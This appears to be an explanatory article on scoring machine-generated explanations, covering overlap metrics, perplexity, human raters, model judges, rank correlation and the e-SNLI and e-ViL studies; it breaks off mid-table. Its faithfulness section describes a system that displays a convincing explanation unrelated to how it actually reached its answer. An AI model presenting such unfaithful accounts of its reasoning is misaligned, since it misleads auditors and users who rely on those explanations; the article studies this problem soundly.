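# Scoring generated explanations: automatic metrics, human judgement, and rewards used as evaluation

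## What a generated explanation is and how it gets a score

A generated explanation is text that a system writes to say why an answer, prediction or recommendation holds, or why the system gave it. *Local Interpretations for Explainable Natural Language Processing* (Luo, Ivison and colleagues, 2021) lists such text as one way to make a single decision by a language system understandable to ordinary users. Others include highlighting the input words that mattered most and examining the model's internal states.

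Generated explanations are used in several settings. An inference system decides whether one sentence follows from another and gives the reason. A question-answering system gives an answer and describes the evidence for it, which may be a passage or a picture. A recommender suggests a film or a hotel and explains why it should suit this user. A fact-checking system marks a claim as true or false and summarises the evidence for its verdict. In each case someone has to judge whether the explanation is good, usually with a numerical score because systems produce thousands of explanations.

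### The man and the truck

Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2018) built *e-SNLI*, a large collection of explanations for inference between sentences. The task is to give each pair of sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, one of three labels: entailment if the premise makes the hypothesis true, contradiction if it rules the hypothesis out, and neutral if it does neither. For example, the premise "A man in an orange vest leans over a pickup truck" and the hypothesis "A man is touching a truck" are labelled entailment. A crowdworker wrote the reference explanation, the text that researchers compare with a system's output. Here it is with three invented candidates.

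| Text | Wording | What is right or wrong with it |
|---|---|---|
| Reference explanation | "Man leans over a pickup truck implies that he is touching it." | Gives the reason |
| Paraphrase | "Anyone leaning over a vehicle has a hand or a hip against it." | Gives the same reason in other words |
| Negated copy | "Man leans over a pickup truck implies that he is not touching it." | Contradicts the label |
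| Bare restatement | "The first sentence entails the second." | Repeats the label without a reason |

Most readers would rank the paraphrase well above the other two candidates. Yet it shares only "over", "a" and "it" with the reference, while the negated copy contains every word of the reference and adds one. The bare restatement is a case of label leakage, in which an explanation gives away the answer by restating it and offers no reason. People write such sentences too. Camburu and colleagues found many formulaic entries, such as the whole premise followed by "implies" and the whole hypothesis, and had 11% of the explanations rewritten.

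The reference may itself be wrong. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, received both sentences and the label, highlighted the words they considered essential and wrote an explanation based on them. The researchers graded a random sample of 1,000 explanations by hand and estimated an error rate of 9.62% overall, but 19.55% for entailment, the label of the truck pair. Often the worker had given only one of several reasons that the pair required. A strict reader could also object that a man can lean over a truck without touching it, which would make both the label and the reference wrong.

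### Three routes to a score

The score can come from a program, a person or a language model acting as a judge. The program, usually called an automatic metric, computes a score without anyone reading the text. Schuff, Adel and colleagues (2022) point out in *Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation* that the usual metrics for free-text explanations measure overlap with a reference. A human rater rates an explanation on a scale or picks the better of two. According to *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026), raters often agree more when they pick, because picking is the simpler task.

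A model judge needs somewhat more setup. According to *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025), whoever runs the judge decides whether it grades one text at a time, compares two or ranks a list, which criteria it applies, and whether it receives a reference. The output is a score, a ranking or a label, sometimes with a justification. For the truck pair, the judge might receive the two sentences, the label and one candidate explanation, and be asked to rate from 1 to 5 how well the explanation supports the label.

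The balance between these routes has shifted quickly. *What Are We Measuring in NLG?* (Yang, Feldhus and colleagues, 2026) used language models to extract the evaluation methods from 3,334 papers on text generation from 2020 to 2025. About 95% of the papers used automatic metrics. The share using model judges rose from under 1% before 2023 to 46% in 2025, overtaking human evaluation, which fell from 51% to 43%. Only 16% of the 2025 papers explicitly compared their judge with people. Most of that literature covers dialogue, translation and summarisation, but people who evaluate explanations report similar habits. *ExCritique* (Hossain, Mudireddy and Hoque, 2026) interviewed nine researchers and practitioners. Those in industry said they almost always default to automated judges for open-ended text, because they have to work fast and human ratings are often infeasible. One academic described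 collecting human ratings for a small subset and comparing them with the automatic scores for the rest.

Cost explains part of this. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* gathers rough figures from earlier studies for the cost and time of scoring 1,000 items. Human judges cost over $1,000 and take days, a model judge costs $10 to $50 and takes hours, and BERTScore, a metric that compares texts through a language model's representations of their words, costs ten cents and takes a few minutes. Model judges can cost even less. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), three language models cost between $0.37 and $4.11 per 1,000 gradings. In *FLOWSTEP* (2026), a study of generated scripts for software workflows, judging all 350 samples cost between $0.07 and $1.41, depending on the model.

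Human prices vary more because they depend on the time and training the task requires. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) reports a cost of about 8 cents per label for crowdworkers who marked TikTok comments for hate speech, and a tenth of a cent for the language model GPT-5.2. Checking an explanation against its premise takes longer than labelling a comment, so a human check probably costs at least 8 cents. *Metric Match* (2026) puts the cost of labelling by expert oncologists at up to $500 an hour.

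The cheaper method is somewhat less accurate. The best judge in *FLOWSTEP* reached an agreement of 0.70 with people, compared with 0.82 between people. Besides price, Chehbouni and colleagues consider the lost income of crowdworkers and the energy and water that large models consume. For practitioners, though, the main constraint seems to be time. One person interviewed by Hossain and colleagues said that the team samples examples instead of inspecting them all, "which is not very satisfactory".

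### What a score stands for

Each of these routes measures a proxy, a quantity that stands in for the quality of an explanation. Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, give the example of socioeconomic status, which nobody can observe, so researchers often use income instead. Income works as a proxy for many people but fails for an artist with a large fortune and a small salary. Word overlap with a reference is also a proxy, and it fails in the same way for the paraphrase in the table. Schuff and colleagues point out that such scores assume a higher proxy value means a greater benefit to the user, and they find no established view on how far this assumption holds.

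A score also serves as a reward when developers train a system to raise it, or keep whichever version scores highest. Chehbouni and colleagues note that model judges now both grade finished systems and supply the training signal for new ones. This double use matters because a proxy can stop being a useful measure once systems compete on it, as Schuff and colleagues observed on a question-answering leaderboard.

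Two properties decide whether a score is worth having. Reliability is whether repeated measurement, or a different rater, gives the same result. Validity is whether the score measures the quality it is supposed to measure. A simple equation separates them:

score = true quality + constant error + random error

Random error varies from one measurement to the next and makes a score unreliable, but averaging many measurements reduces it. Constant error shifts every measurement in the same direction and makes a score invalid, and averaging does not remove it. Jacobs and Wallach illustrate the difference with body height. Readings from a ruler scatter around the true value, so their average converges on it. On dating websites, both men and women overstate their height, men more often and by more, so the average stays too high however many profiles are included.

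They also describe a New York teacher with over 26 years of experience whom a statistical model of teacher effectiveness scored 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. Teaching ability is unlikely to change that fast, so the score was unreliable, and an unreliable score can hardly be valid for a single case. Automatic metrics are more often reliable but not valid. For example, a program that scores explanations by word count gives the same explanation the same score every time, so it is perfectly reliable, but it ranks the negated copy above the reference because the copy is one word longer.

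### Comparing two orderings

Researchers usually argue that a score is valid by showing that it ranks explanations in much the same order as people do. Rank correlation measures this agreement on a scale from −1, when one order is the reverse of the other, to 1, when the two are identical. A value near 0 means that knowing one order is little help in guessing the other.

Suppose that people rank five explanations from best (1) to worst (5), and that two metrics rank the same five.

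| Explanation | People | Metric 1 | Metric 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| D | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| E | 5 | 4 | 1 |

Five items form ten pairs. Metric 1 puts eight pairs in the same order as people and reverses two, A with B and D with E. Kendall's τ (tau), a common rank correlation, is the number of pairs in the same order minus the number reversed, divided by the total number of pairs. For Metric 1, τ is (8 − 2) / 10 = 0.6. Metric 2 keeps A to D in the same order as people but places E, which people ranked last, at the top. That reverses four pairs, so τ is (6 − 4) / 10 = 0.2.

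Spearman's ρ (rho), the other common choice, squares the differences between ranks, so it gives more weight to large displacements. It is 0.8 for Metric 1 and 0 for Metric 2. A τ of 0.6 and a ρ of 0.8 can therefore describe the same data, so comparing one study's τ with another's ρ is a mistake. For a sense of scale, *XAI-Arena* (Hu Fleischhauer, Zharova and colleagues, 2026) reports a ρ of 0.693 between a model judge's ratings and people's ratings of charts and other outputs that explain the predictions of machine-learning models.

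Both coefficients depend only on order, so a judge that scores every explanation two points too high can still reach 1. More seriously, a high correlation with human ratings is evidence of validity only if those ratings are valid. Chehbouni and colleagues argue that they often are not, because studies define their criteria inconsistently or not at all.

### Plausible and faithful

Even careful raters cannot judge everything about an explanation. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) separates plausibility, how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, how accurately it reflects the process that produced the system's answer. In a thought experiment, Schuff and colleagues keep the explanation but replace the system behind it, which shows that faithfulness can change while plausibility stays the same.

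Suppose a system labels the truck pair "entailment" because it has connected leaning over something with touching it, and it displays the reference explanation. A second system displays the same explanation but ignores the premise and picks the label from the wording of the hypothesis alone. The explanation is equally plausible in both cases, but it is a false account of how the second system arrived at the label. A score that depends only on the text can't reflect this difference, whether it comes from a program, a person or a model judge.

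The second system is plausible. Camburu and colleagues trained a network that received only the hypothesis, and it chose the right label for 66 of the first 100 test pairs. A similar network that had to write explanations from the hypothesis alone got only about 7 of 100 right. So if a system explains the truck pair well, the part that writes the explanation has probably processed the premise, but a different part may have chosen the label without it.

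Researchers can also carry out a version of the swap. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) draws on a 2018 test by Adebayo and colleagues, in which researchers replace a model's learned weights with random ones and rerun the explanation method. If the output stays the same, the method explains nothing about the model.

Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that human judgement should not be used to measure faithfulness, because people who could tell whether an explanation matched the model's reasoning would not need the explanation. The argument seems to extend to model judges. Hu Fleischhauer and colleagues had a model judge rate faithfulness as one of eight qualities, but it received only a description of the model, its prediction and the explanation, and had no access to the model's computation. Its rating is better read as a measure of how faithful the explanation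 looks. Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate the harm an unfaithful explanation can do with a criminal court judge who reads a prediction of reoffending together with a convincing but unfaithful explanation, and believes it.

Faithfulness comes in degrees, and researchers have to estimate it through proxies. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that these proxies rest on different assumptions, so their results can differ between tasks and models. Researchers therefore disagree about the faithfulness of the explanations that language models give of their own answers. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports that such explanations help other models predict what the explaining model will do, and that for the best models they correct roughly a third of the wrong predictions. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) expresses doubt that these explanations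 reflect genuine introspection and describes the existing tests of faithfulness as unsuitable for them.

How much this matters depends on why someone wants the explanation. A student who asks why the man must be touching the truck needs a sound reason, and it makes little difference whether the system used that reason itself. An auditor who asks why a system rejected a loan application needs to know what actually drove the decision, and a sound reason that played no part in it is worse than none. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that a measurement that is valid enough in one context may not be valid in another, so users have to re-examine it for each new use, and more strictly when the stakes are high. This also applies when a score used to compare finished systems is then used to train new ones. Any score for explanations therefore needs evidence that it is valid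 for the purpose at hand.

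## Informativeness, relevance and fluency as separate qualities

To check whether a score is valid, we first have to say which quality it should measure. Studies of explanations repeatedly consider informativeness, relevance and fluency. Informativeness is whether the text tells readers something they need and don't already know. Relevance is whether the content bears on the particular answer being explained. Fluency is whether the text reads as well-formed language.

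A rater can judge fluency from the text alone, but needs to see the input and the answer as well to judge relevance. Judging informativeness requires some knowledge of the reader, because a sentence that tells a child something new can be obvious to an adult. Belz, Mille and Thomson (2025), in *The QCET Taxonomy of Standard Quality Criterion Names and Definitions*, sort 111 qualities partly by what a rater has to compare the text with. They place informativeness among the qualities of the text alone, which only works if all raters have roughly the same reader in mind.

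### Taking the truck explanation apart

Here are three more invented explanations for the truck pair, in which a man in an orange vest leans over a pickup truck and so touches it. Each is meant to have only one of the three qualities.

| Text | Quality it has | Why it lacks the others |
|---|---|---|
| "Orange is a colour, and a vest is a garment." | Fluency | Every reader knows this, and it has no bearing on touching |
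| "Man he lean over truck, premise it say." | Relevance | The reader has just read this, in better English |
| "Vest orange wear so driver see man." | Informativeness, in a loose sense | It has no bearing on touching, and the grammar is broken |

The sentence about drivers is harder to classify. It may tell the reader something new, but a reader who wants to know why the man must be touching the truck does not need it, so it isn't informative by the definition above. It would count as informative only if the word meant "new", or if the reader had a different question, such as why the man is dressed that way. Informativeness in the strict sense therefore includes relevance, but a text can be relevant without being informative. A researcher who wants scales that can vary independently would have to ask about novelty and relevance separately.

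Fluency is easier to separate. The explanation "Lean over mean hand or hip on truck" is broken English but still gives the reason. With enough errors, though, the reader could no longer work out the reason, and informativeness would fall too.

### Clarity, sufficiency, conciseness and truth

Clarity is how easily a reader grasps the meaning. A text can be fluent but unclear, as in "The man's posture is of a kind that establishes the relation in question", or clear but not fluent, as in "Man lean on truck. Lean on is touch. So man touch truck." Fluency also differs from grammaticality. Belz and colleagues point out that a different word or sentence structure might still make a text without grammatical errors more fluent. They also distinguish fluency from readability, which depends on things like short words and short sentences. A string of very short, repetitive sentences would score well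 on readability and badly on fluency.

An explanation is sufficient if it contains everything the answer depends on. The truck inference has at least two steps: a pickup truck is a truck, and leaning over it involves touching it. "A pickup truck is a kind of truck" is true, relevant and necessary, but not sufficient. The faulty references in *e-SNLI* were often insufficient.

Conciseness is the absence of words that add nothing. According to Belz and colleagues, informativeness can refer to the density of information, to its sufficiency, or to both. Density and sufficiency can conflict, since an explanation that spends sixty words on the two steps is sufficient but not dense. The right amount of information depends on the reader. *A Study of Automatic Metrics for the Evaluation of Natural Language Explanations* (Clinciu, Eshghi and Hastie, 2021) cites earlier research in which people preferred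 short explanations with just enough detail, and another study in which expert users wanted every possible reason, stated as precisely and briefly as possible.

Truth is separate from all of these qualities. "A man who leans over a truck is always standing on its roof" is fluent, clear, concise and relevant, but false. Close reading may not reveal that a text is false. Wang, Li and Chen (2025) observe in *Can Explanations Improve Recommendations?* that a language model can produce several plausible reasons why a customer chose a place, not all of which reflect the customer's actual reason.

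### What studies measure under these names

Researchers use these terms inconsistently. Howcroft, Belz and colleagues (2020), in *Twenty Years of Confusion in Human Evaluation*, examined 165 papers from 2000 to 2019 in which people evaluated generated text. The papers contained 478 evaluations of single qualities under 204 names, which the team reduced to 71 distinct qualities. "Fluency" had 15 meanings, more than half of them combinations such as grammaticality plus readability. "Informativeness" had four, including the amount of information in a text and the correctness of its content relative to the input. The papers did not define the quality being rated in 279 of the 478 evaluations, and in 311 they did not give the question that raters answered.

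Belz and colleagues compare three papers from 2020 that describe fluency differently. The first mentioned only "judging the question fluency". The second defined fluency as being grammatical and syntactically well-formed, and the third as following the grammar and according with the correct logic. A grammatical but illogical explanation would score well on fluency under the second paper's definition and badly under the third's.

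The exact figure of 15 is uncertain because sorting the evaluations required judgement. When nine members of Howcroft and colleagues' team tested the scheme on a sample of papers, their agreement on which standard quality an evaluation measured was only 0.12 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. The five most consistent members reached 0.25. The team revised the guidelines again before the final round, and attributed part of the disagreement to papers that omitted necessary details. The general finding doesn't depend on one team's sorting, however. *Towards Standard Criteria for human evaluation of Chatbots* (2021) reports that nearly half of the "Fluency" criteria in its sample were really grammaticality or naturalness.

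This makes it risky to compare fluency scores across papers. It may also affect the ratings themselves. According to *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022), vague criteria can lower agreement between raters and make results harder to reproduce, although well-specified evaluations cost more.

Researchers then tried to standardise evaluations. *The Human Evaluation Datasheet 1.0* (2021) is a form on which researchers record what type of quality they assessed, in which aspect of the text, and relative to what. The QCET taxonomy extended the 71 qualities to 111 after further surveys. To decide what an existing evaluation measured, Belz and colleagues look at the name, the definition and the question put to raters, and go by the question if these conflict. For example, they classify "naturalness" in a 2018 study as native-speaker likeness because the question was whether a native speaker could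 have produced the text. Adoption has been slow, and Belz, Mille and colleagues (2024) found that researchers still used widely differing names and definitions four years after the first calls for a standard.

### The ExBAN study

The same confusion affects one of the few studies that had people rate explanations on separate scales. Clinciu and colleagues collected explanations of three Bayesian networks, diagrams whose arrows show how some variables influence the probability of others. One linked burglary and earthquake to a house alarm, another linked cloudy weather, rain and a sprinkler to wet grass, and the third linked a harvest and a subsidy to the cost of a product and whether people buy it.

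The researchers recruited 85 people on social media to describe the diagrams in their own words, rather than using system-generated explanations. This gave 83 or 84 usable explanations per diagram. The researchers corrected misspellings and missing punctuation by hand, which probably removed some of the variation in fluency. A different group then rated the explanations. Each rater saw the diagrams, a short story about each, and five explanations per diagram. Of the 96 respondents, 56 passed validation.

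Raters scored explanations on two scales from 1 to 7. The Clarity question was "How clear the meaning of an explanation is". The Informativeness question was "How relevant the information of an explanation is", but the ends of its scale were labelled "Not Informative" and "Very Informative". If raters followed the question, the Informativeness scores measure relevance. Yet "The grass is getting wet" received a median Informativeness score of 1.5, although wet grass is part of the diagram. Some raters seem to have followed the labels instead and scored the sentence low because it added so little.

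Raters often disagreed, so the researchers removed contested explanations. They counted ratings of 5 or more as good and lower ratings as bad, and dropped any explanation for which the two counts differed by no more than one. An explanation with three ratings was therefore kept only if all three were good or all three were bad. The removals left 54, 34 and 54 explanations for the three diagrams. Krippendorff's alpha was then 0.377 for Informativeness and 0.319 for Clarity, but only 0.202 and 0.182 for the sprinkler diagram. These figures overstate how well people agree on explanations in general, because the most disputed ones were removed.

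Informativeness and Clarity nevertheless had a correlation of 0.82 with each other. Some explanations did separate them:

| Explanation | Informativeness | Clarity |
|---|---|---|
| "The grass is getting wet." | 1.5 | 7 |
| "Subsidy and harvest independently affect cost. Cost affects buys." | 6 | 2.5 |
| "The harvest and subsidy contribute to the cost, cost then buys??" | 2 | 1.5 |
| "The alarm is triggered by a burglary or an earthquake." | 7 | 7 |
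| "Sensors = Alarm = prevention or ALERT." | 1 | 1 |

The sentence about the grass is the only explanation Clinciu and colleagues found with high Clarity and very low Informativeness, so it shows that a clear explanation can be uninformative, but not that this is common. The two texts about subsidies describe almost the same chain of influences, yet their Informativeness scores are four points apart. The question marks and loose grammar may have lowered the second text's score, but with so few raters per explanation, the gap could also be chance.

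### Two readings of the 0.82

One possible explanation is that the qualities go together in real texts. Someone who understands a diagram tends to describe it completely and clearly, while someone who doesn't may write "Sensors = Alarm = prevention or ALERT". Removing contested explanations probably strengthened the link, since it left mostly texts that people considered clearly good or clearly bad.

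Alternatively, raters may have formed one overall impression that influenced their scores on both scales. Psychologists call this the halo effect. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) traces the idea to a 1920 study by Thorndike and quotes a later definition: "the influence of a global evaluation on evaluations of individual attributes".

A rough calculation suggests that the texts alone cannot account for the whole correlation. Random error weakens correlations, so if the errors on two scales are independent, the correlation between them cannot be much higher than the square root of the product of their reliabilities. For an average of k ratings, with agreement a between single raters, the standard estimate is:

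reliability = k × a / (1 + (k − 1) × a)

The 56 raters gave about 840 ratings per scale to about 250 explanations, or about 3.4 ratings per explanation. With the two alphas, this gives reliabilities of about 0.67 for Informativeness and 0.61 for Clarity, which would limit their correlation to about 0.64 if the rating errors on the two scales were independent. Five ratings per explanation would raise that limit only to about 0.73. The observed correlation of 0.82 is higher, which suggests that the errors were related. The calculation is only approximate because it treats alpha as a measure of reliability and medians as averages.

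Related errors could also have causes other than a halo effect. Each rater filled in both scales, so a generous rater would have raised both scores for every text. A rater who misunderstood an explanation might also honestly have found it both unclear and uninformative.

Two experiments could distinguish between the readings. In the first, one group would rate only Informativeness and another only Clarity. If the correlation stayed high after correcting for random error, it would have to come from the texts, but if it fell sharply, much of the 0.82 would come from the raters. In the second, researchers would change one quality and see whether the rating of the other changed. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* describes a similar test for language models, in which the model rates one attribute of an item on a 7-point scale, with or without a positive or negative description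 of an unrelated attribute. For explanations, researchers could add grammatical errors to the truck explanation without obscuring its reason. If Informativeness ratings fell, that would suggest a halo effect. Researchers could also delete one of the two steps and see whether fluency ratings fell.

Estimates of halo effects in other kinds of text depend heavily on the method. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) examined scores for student essays and estimated halo as the correlation that remained between a rater's scores on different traits after a statistical model had accounted for other influences. The same human raters had values from 0 to 0.26 when the researchers fitted the statistical model to them alone, and from 0.36 to 0.59 when they fitted it to people and model judges together. The original comparison had put most of the human values below those of the judges, but in the joint analysis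 no model judge had a higher value than the more halo-prone of the two human raters. The study concludes that halo values from different set-ups cannot be compared.

Model judges can show a similar pattern when they grade several qualities at once. In *Style Outweighs Substance* (2024), judges gave an overall preference and separate preferences for completeness, conciseness, style, safety and correctness. Across the models they graded, style correlated perfectly with the overall score, and conciseness only weakly. Style may have driven the overall verdict, the overall verdict may have driven the style score, or better models may write in a better style. As a precaution, *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* had its language models judge one criterion at a time in the main experiments.

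### Scoring the qualities by program

The usual program-based score for fluency is perplexity, which measures how poorly a language model predicts a text. The model reads the text from left to right and assigns a probability to each word, given the words before it. (In practice the units are often parts of words.) For N words with probabilities p₁ to p_N:

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N)

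Suppose a language model gives the four words of a text probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4. Their product is 1/256, so the perplexity is the fourth root of 256, which is 4, as if the model had chosen each word from four equally likely options. A lower perplexity means a more predictable text, which researchers take as a sign of fluency. Some use the average log-likelihood instead, which carries the same information.

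Predictable text is often fluent, but predictability is not the same as fluency. An unusual word raises perplexity even when it is the right one, so "has a hand or a hip against it" may score worse than a stock phrase. Repetition can lower perplexity, because a model easily predicts a sentence that has just appeared. The negated copy of the truck explanation may score almost as well as the original. Perplexity also depends on the language model used to compute it, so Belz and colleagues treat it as a quality relative to an outside standard, namely that model.

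Resemblance to ordinary human writing is also different from polish. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (Anand, Singh and colleagues, 2026) compared how language models continued the openings of human texts. Some models had only learned to predict text, while others had been trained further as assistants. In all five genres tested, from news to fiction, the assistants' continuations shared fewer long word sequences with a large collection of human writing than those of their counterparts without the further training. The study measured word overlap, not perplexity, but its result is a reason not to treat closeness to existing text as a measure of good writing.

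Likelihoods can also serve as scores for relevance and informativeness. One possible relevance score compares how likely the explanation is with and without the input:

relevance = log p(explanation | input) − log p(explanation)

After reading the pair about trucks, the model assigns a higher probability to a sentence about trucks, but not to one about the weather. However, the probability rises most for a copy of the premise, and the formula does not measure whether a sentence's content supports the answer.

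For informativeness, a program can measure how much the explanation raises the probability of the right answer:

informativeness = log p(answer | input, explanation) − log p(answer | input)

Suppose a model gives "entailment" a probability of 0.6 from the two sentences alone, and 0.9 when the reason is added. The gain in log probability is 0.58 bits. A restatement of the label might raise the probability to 0.99, a gain of 0.72 bits, and so score higher than the reason. The score also doesn't account for human readers, who may already know information that the model lacked. An alternative is to reward explanations that are unlikely given the input, on the grounds that they must contain something new. This penalises restatements, but it would give random words the highest score.

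Papers often don't state which quality an automatic metric is meant to measure. Yang and colleagues checked 183 mentions of automatic metrics in 50 papers and found that only 21 to 36% specified the quality. They also found that researchers now use fluency and informativeness less often as criteria for evaluating dialogue and summaries. For dialogue, Yang and colleagues suggest that newer models have made basic quality more common. That may also help explain why model judges agree poorly with people on fluency, with a median correlation near or below 0.4 in the same analysis. If almost every text is fluent, the remaining differences are small and a ranking by fluency is mostly noise.

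## Similarity to a reference explanation

The most common automatic metrics measure how closely an explanation resembles a reference explanation, on the assumption that a text similar to a good one is also good. They do not score informativeness or fluency directly. BLEU, ROUGE and METEOR compare the words of the two texts, while BERTScore and BLEURT use a language model to compare their meanings. Researchers developed BLEU and METEOR for machine translation and ROUGE for summaries. A source text limits what a good translation or summary can contain more tightly than a question limits its possible explanations.

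### Counting shared words

BLEU starts from n-gram precision. An n-gram is a run of n consecutive words, and precision is the share of the candidate's n-grams that the reference also contains:

pₙ = (n-grams in the candidate that also occur in the reference) / (all n-grams in the candidate)

An n-gram counts at most as often as it occurs in the reference, so a candidate gains nothing by repeating "truck" twelve times.

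The reference for the truck pair has 12 words: "Man leans over a pickup truck implies that he is touching it." A good paraphrase is "Leaning over the truck puts his body in contact with it". Only three of its 11 words ("over", "truck" and "it") are in the reference, so its single-word precision is 3/11, or 0.27. If we insert "not" before "touching" in the reference, 12 of the 13 words match and the precision is 0.92.

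Precision alone would favour very short texts, since the one-word candidate "truck" would score 1/1. BLEU therefore includes a brevity penalty, where c is the length of the candidate and r the length of the reference:

brevity penalty = 1 if c ≥ r, and e^(1 − r/c) if c < r

The penalty reduces the score of "truck" to almost nothing. The paraphrase is one word shorter than the reference, so its penalty is a mild 0.91. The usual version of BLEU combines the precisions for runs of one to four words:

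BLEU = brevity penalty × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

The negated copy has precisions of 12/13, 10/12, 8/11 and 7/10, which gives a BLEU of 0.79. The paraphrase shares no two consecutive words with the reference, so p₂ is 0, which makes the whole score 0. Many programs add a small amount to zero counts, or pool the counts of a whole test set before dividing. Papers often multiply the score by 100.

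ROUGE mainly measures recall. According to the formulas in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), ROUGE-N divides the number of matching n-grams by the number in the reference, not the number in the candidate. ROUGE-L finds the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with or without gaps, and divides its length by the length of the reference. The negated copy contains the entire reference in order, so its ROUGE-L is a perfect 1.

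METEOR is more tolerant. It pairs up identical words, then words with the same stem, such as "leaning" and "leans", and then synonyms. The original version computes the precision P and recall R of these matches and combines them:

METEOR = 10PR / (R + 9P) × (1 − 0.5 × (chunks / matches)³)

The first part gives recall much more weight than precision. A chunk is a run of matched words that are adjacent in both texts, so the second part lowers the score when the matches are scattered.

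Here are the scores for three candidates, with METEOR limited to identical words and stems. The third candidate merely repeats the hypothesis.

| Candidate | Single-word precision | BLEU | ROUGE-L | METEOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Leaning over the truck puts his body in contact with it." | 0.27 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.27 |
| "Man leans over a pickup truck implies that he is not touching it." | 0.92 | 0.79 | 1 | 0.99 |
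| "A man is touching a truck." | 0.83 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.33 |

Only the paraphrase explains anything correctly, yet no column puts it first, and METEOR puts it last.

### Comparing meanings

BERTScore replaces exact matches with degrees of similarity. A language model turns each word into an embedding, a list of numbers that depends on the word and its context, and words with similar uses tend to have similar embeddings. The program computes the similarity s(i, j) between every reference word i and every candidate word j, usually as the cosine of the angle between their embeddings. Each word then keeps only its best match:

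recall = average over all reference words i of the highest s(i, j)

precision = average over all candidate words j of the highest s(i, j)

BERTScore F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose the reference is "touching it" and the candidate is "contact with it", with these invented similarities:

| | "contact" | "with" | "it" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "touching" | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| "it" | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.9 |

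The best matches for the two reference words are 0.8 and 0.9, so recall is 0.85. The best matches for the three candidate words are 0.8, 0.5 and 0.9, so precision is 0.73. Together these give an F1 of 0.79. Exact matching would have matched only "it".

This helps the paraphrase of the truck explanation, but also the negated copy. Every word of the reference still has a nearly identical match in the copy, and "not" is only one of the 13 words averaged for precision.

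BERTScore values also tend to be close together. *What Comes Next?* (2026), a benchmark for generated stories, used BERTScore and model judges to score 32 system configurations. On a 0–10 scale, BERTScore ranged only from 8.02 to 9.08, while the judges' scores ranged from 3.30 to 9.39. The two rankings were still fairly similar, with a Spearman correlation of 0.70. A BERTScore of 0.85 therefore means little by itself, and small differences can matter.

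BLEURT scores similarity with a language model rather than a fixed formula. The model takes the reference and the candidate together as input and outputs a number. It was trained on artificially altered sentences and on human ratings, so whether it penalises an inserted "not" depends on what it learned from those examples.

### Three premises

The argument for all these metrics has three premises: the reference is good, good explanations resemble it, and the metric captures the resemblance.

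Reference explanations are often good, but they can't be relied on. In *e-SNLI*, nearly a fifth of the references for entailment were faulty. *WT5?!* (2020) found worse examples in CoS-E, a collection of explanations for commonsense questions. For a question about what little Sarah thought boys had, the answer is "cooties" and the reference explanation is "american horror comedy film directed". For another, about what you fill with ink to print, the answer is "printer" and the explanation is "health complications". A sensible explanation would score close to zero against either reference.

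*e-ViL* (2021), a benchmark for explanations of answers about pictures, had people rate the reference explanations of three datasets without telling them that these were references. The raters answered "no" or "weak no" for between 9% and 17% of the references when asked whether the explanation justified the answer. One of the datasets reused explanations from *e-SNLI* but replaced the written premise with a photograph. Before filtering, 36% of those explanations were of low quality, partly because they referred to the wording of the missing premise.

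The premise that good explanations resemble the reference is even weaker. *e-ViL* gives the example of a picture with the question "Is the girl happy?" and the answer "Yes". One correct explanation is that she has a big smile, and another is that her team has just scored a goal. Even a metric that handled synonyms perfectly would give these a low similarity score, because they are different reasons.

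Camburu and colleagues measured how closely people's explanations resemble each other. They had three explanations for every test pair in *e-SNLI*, and scored the third against the other two. The human explanations reached a BLEU of 22.51 out of 100. One of their models reached 22.40, although only 34.68% of its explanations were correct among the pairs it had labelled correctly in a hand-checked sample. If resemblance were a good sign of quality, people should have scored much higher than this model. They concluded that BLEU was unreliable for the task and relied on human evaluation instead.

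This problem has probably grown. Yang and colleagues point out that current language models are good at paraphrasing and at finding valid alternatives that do not share one annotator's vocabulary. An overlap-based metric penalises models for both.

The last premise, that the metric captures resemblance, fails in the truck example because a single word reverses the meaning. Numbers cause similar problems. *From Issues to Insights* (2026), a study of generated explanations about software, considered BLEU, ROUGE, METEOR and BERTScore but rejected all four because they often penalised valid paraphrases and missed errors such as a file limit of "500MB" instead of "50MB". For explanations of recommendations, *Rank, Don't Generate* (2026) argues that overlap metrics mainly reward a similar style. Metrics based on meaning handle paraphrases better, but a text can be close in meaning to the reference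 and still contradict the evidence.

### The e-ViL study

A metric with false premises could still be useful if it ranked explanations as people do. *e-ViL* tested this on what was then the largest set of human ratings of generated explanations, covering four models and three datasets. VQA-X has fairly simple questions about photographs, e-SNLI-VE is the version of *e-SNLI* with photographs, and VCR has questions about film scenes, often about what people intend or feel.

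For each model and dataset, the researchers drew 300 explanations of correct answers. Workers on Mechanical Turk first answered the question themselves, then judged whether the explanation justified the correct answer. The researchers discarded ratings from workers who had answered wrongly. "Yes" counted as 1, "weak yes" as 2/3, "weak no" as 1/3 and "no" as 0, and each explanation's score was the average of up to three ratings. For 34 explanations, all three workers had answered wrongly, which left 3,566 explanations.

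These are the Spearman correlations between the metrics and the human ratings. CIDEr is a metric for image captions that gives more weight to rare n-grams.

| Metric | All datasets | VQA-X | e-SNLI-VE | VCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERTScore | 0.293 | 0.431 | 0.189 | 0.138 |
| METEOR | 0.288 | 0.438 | 0.186 | 0.113 |
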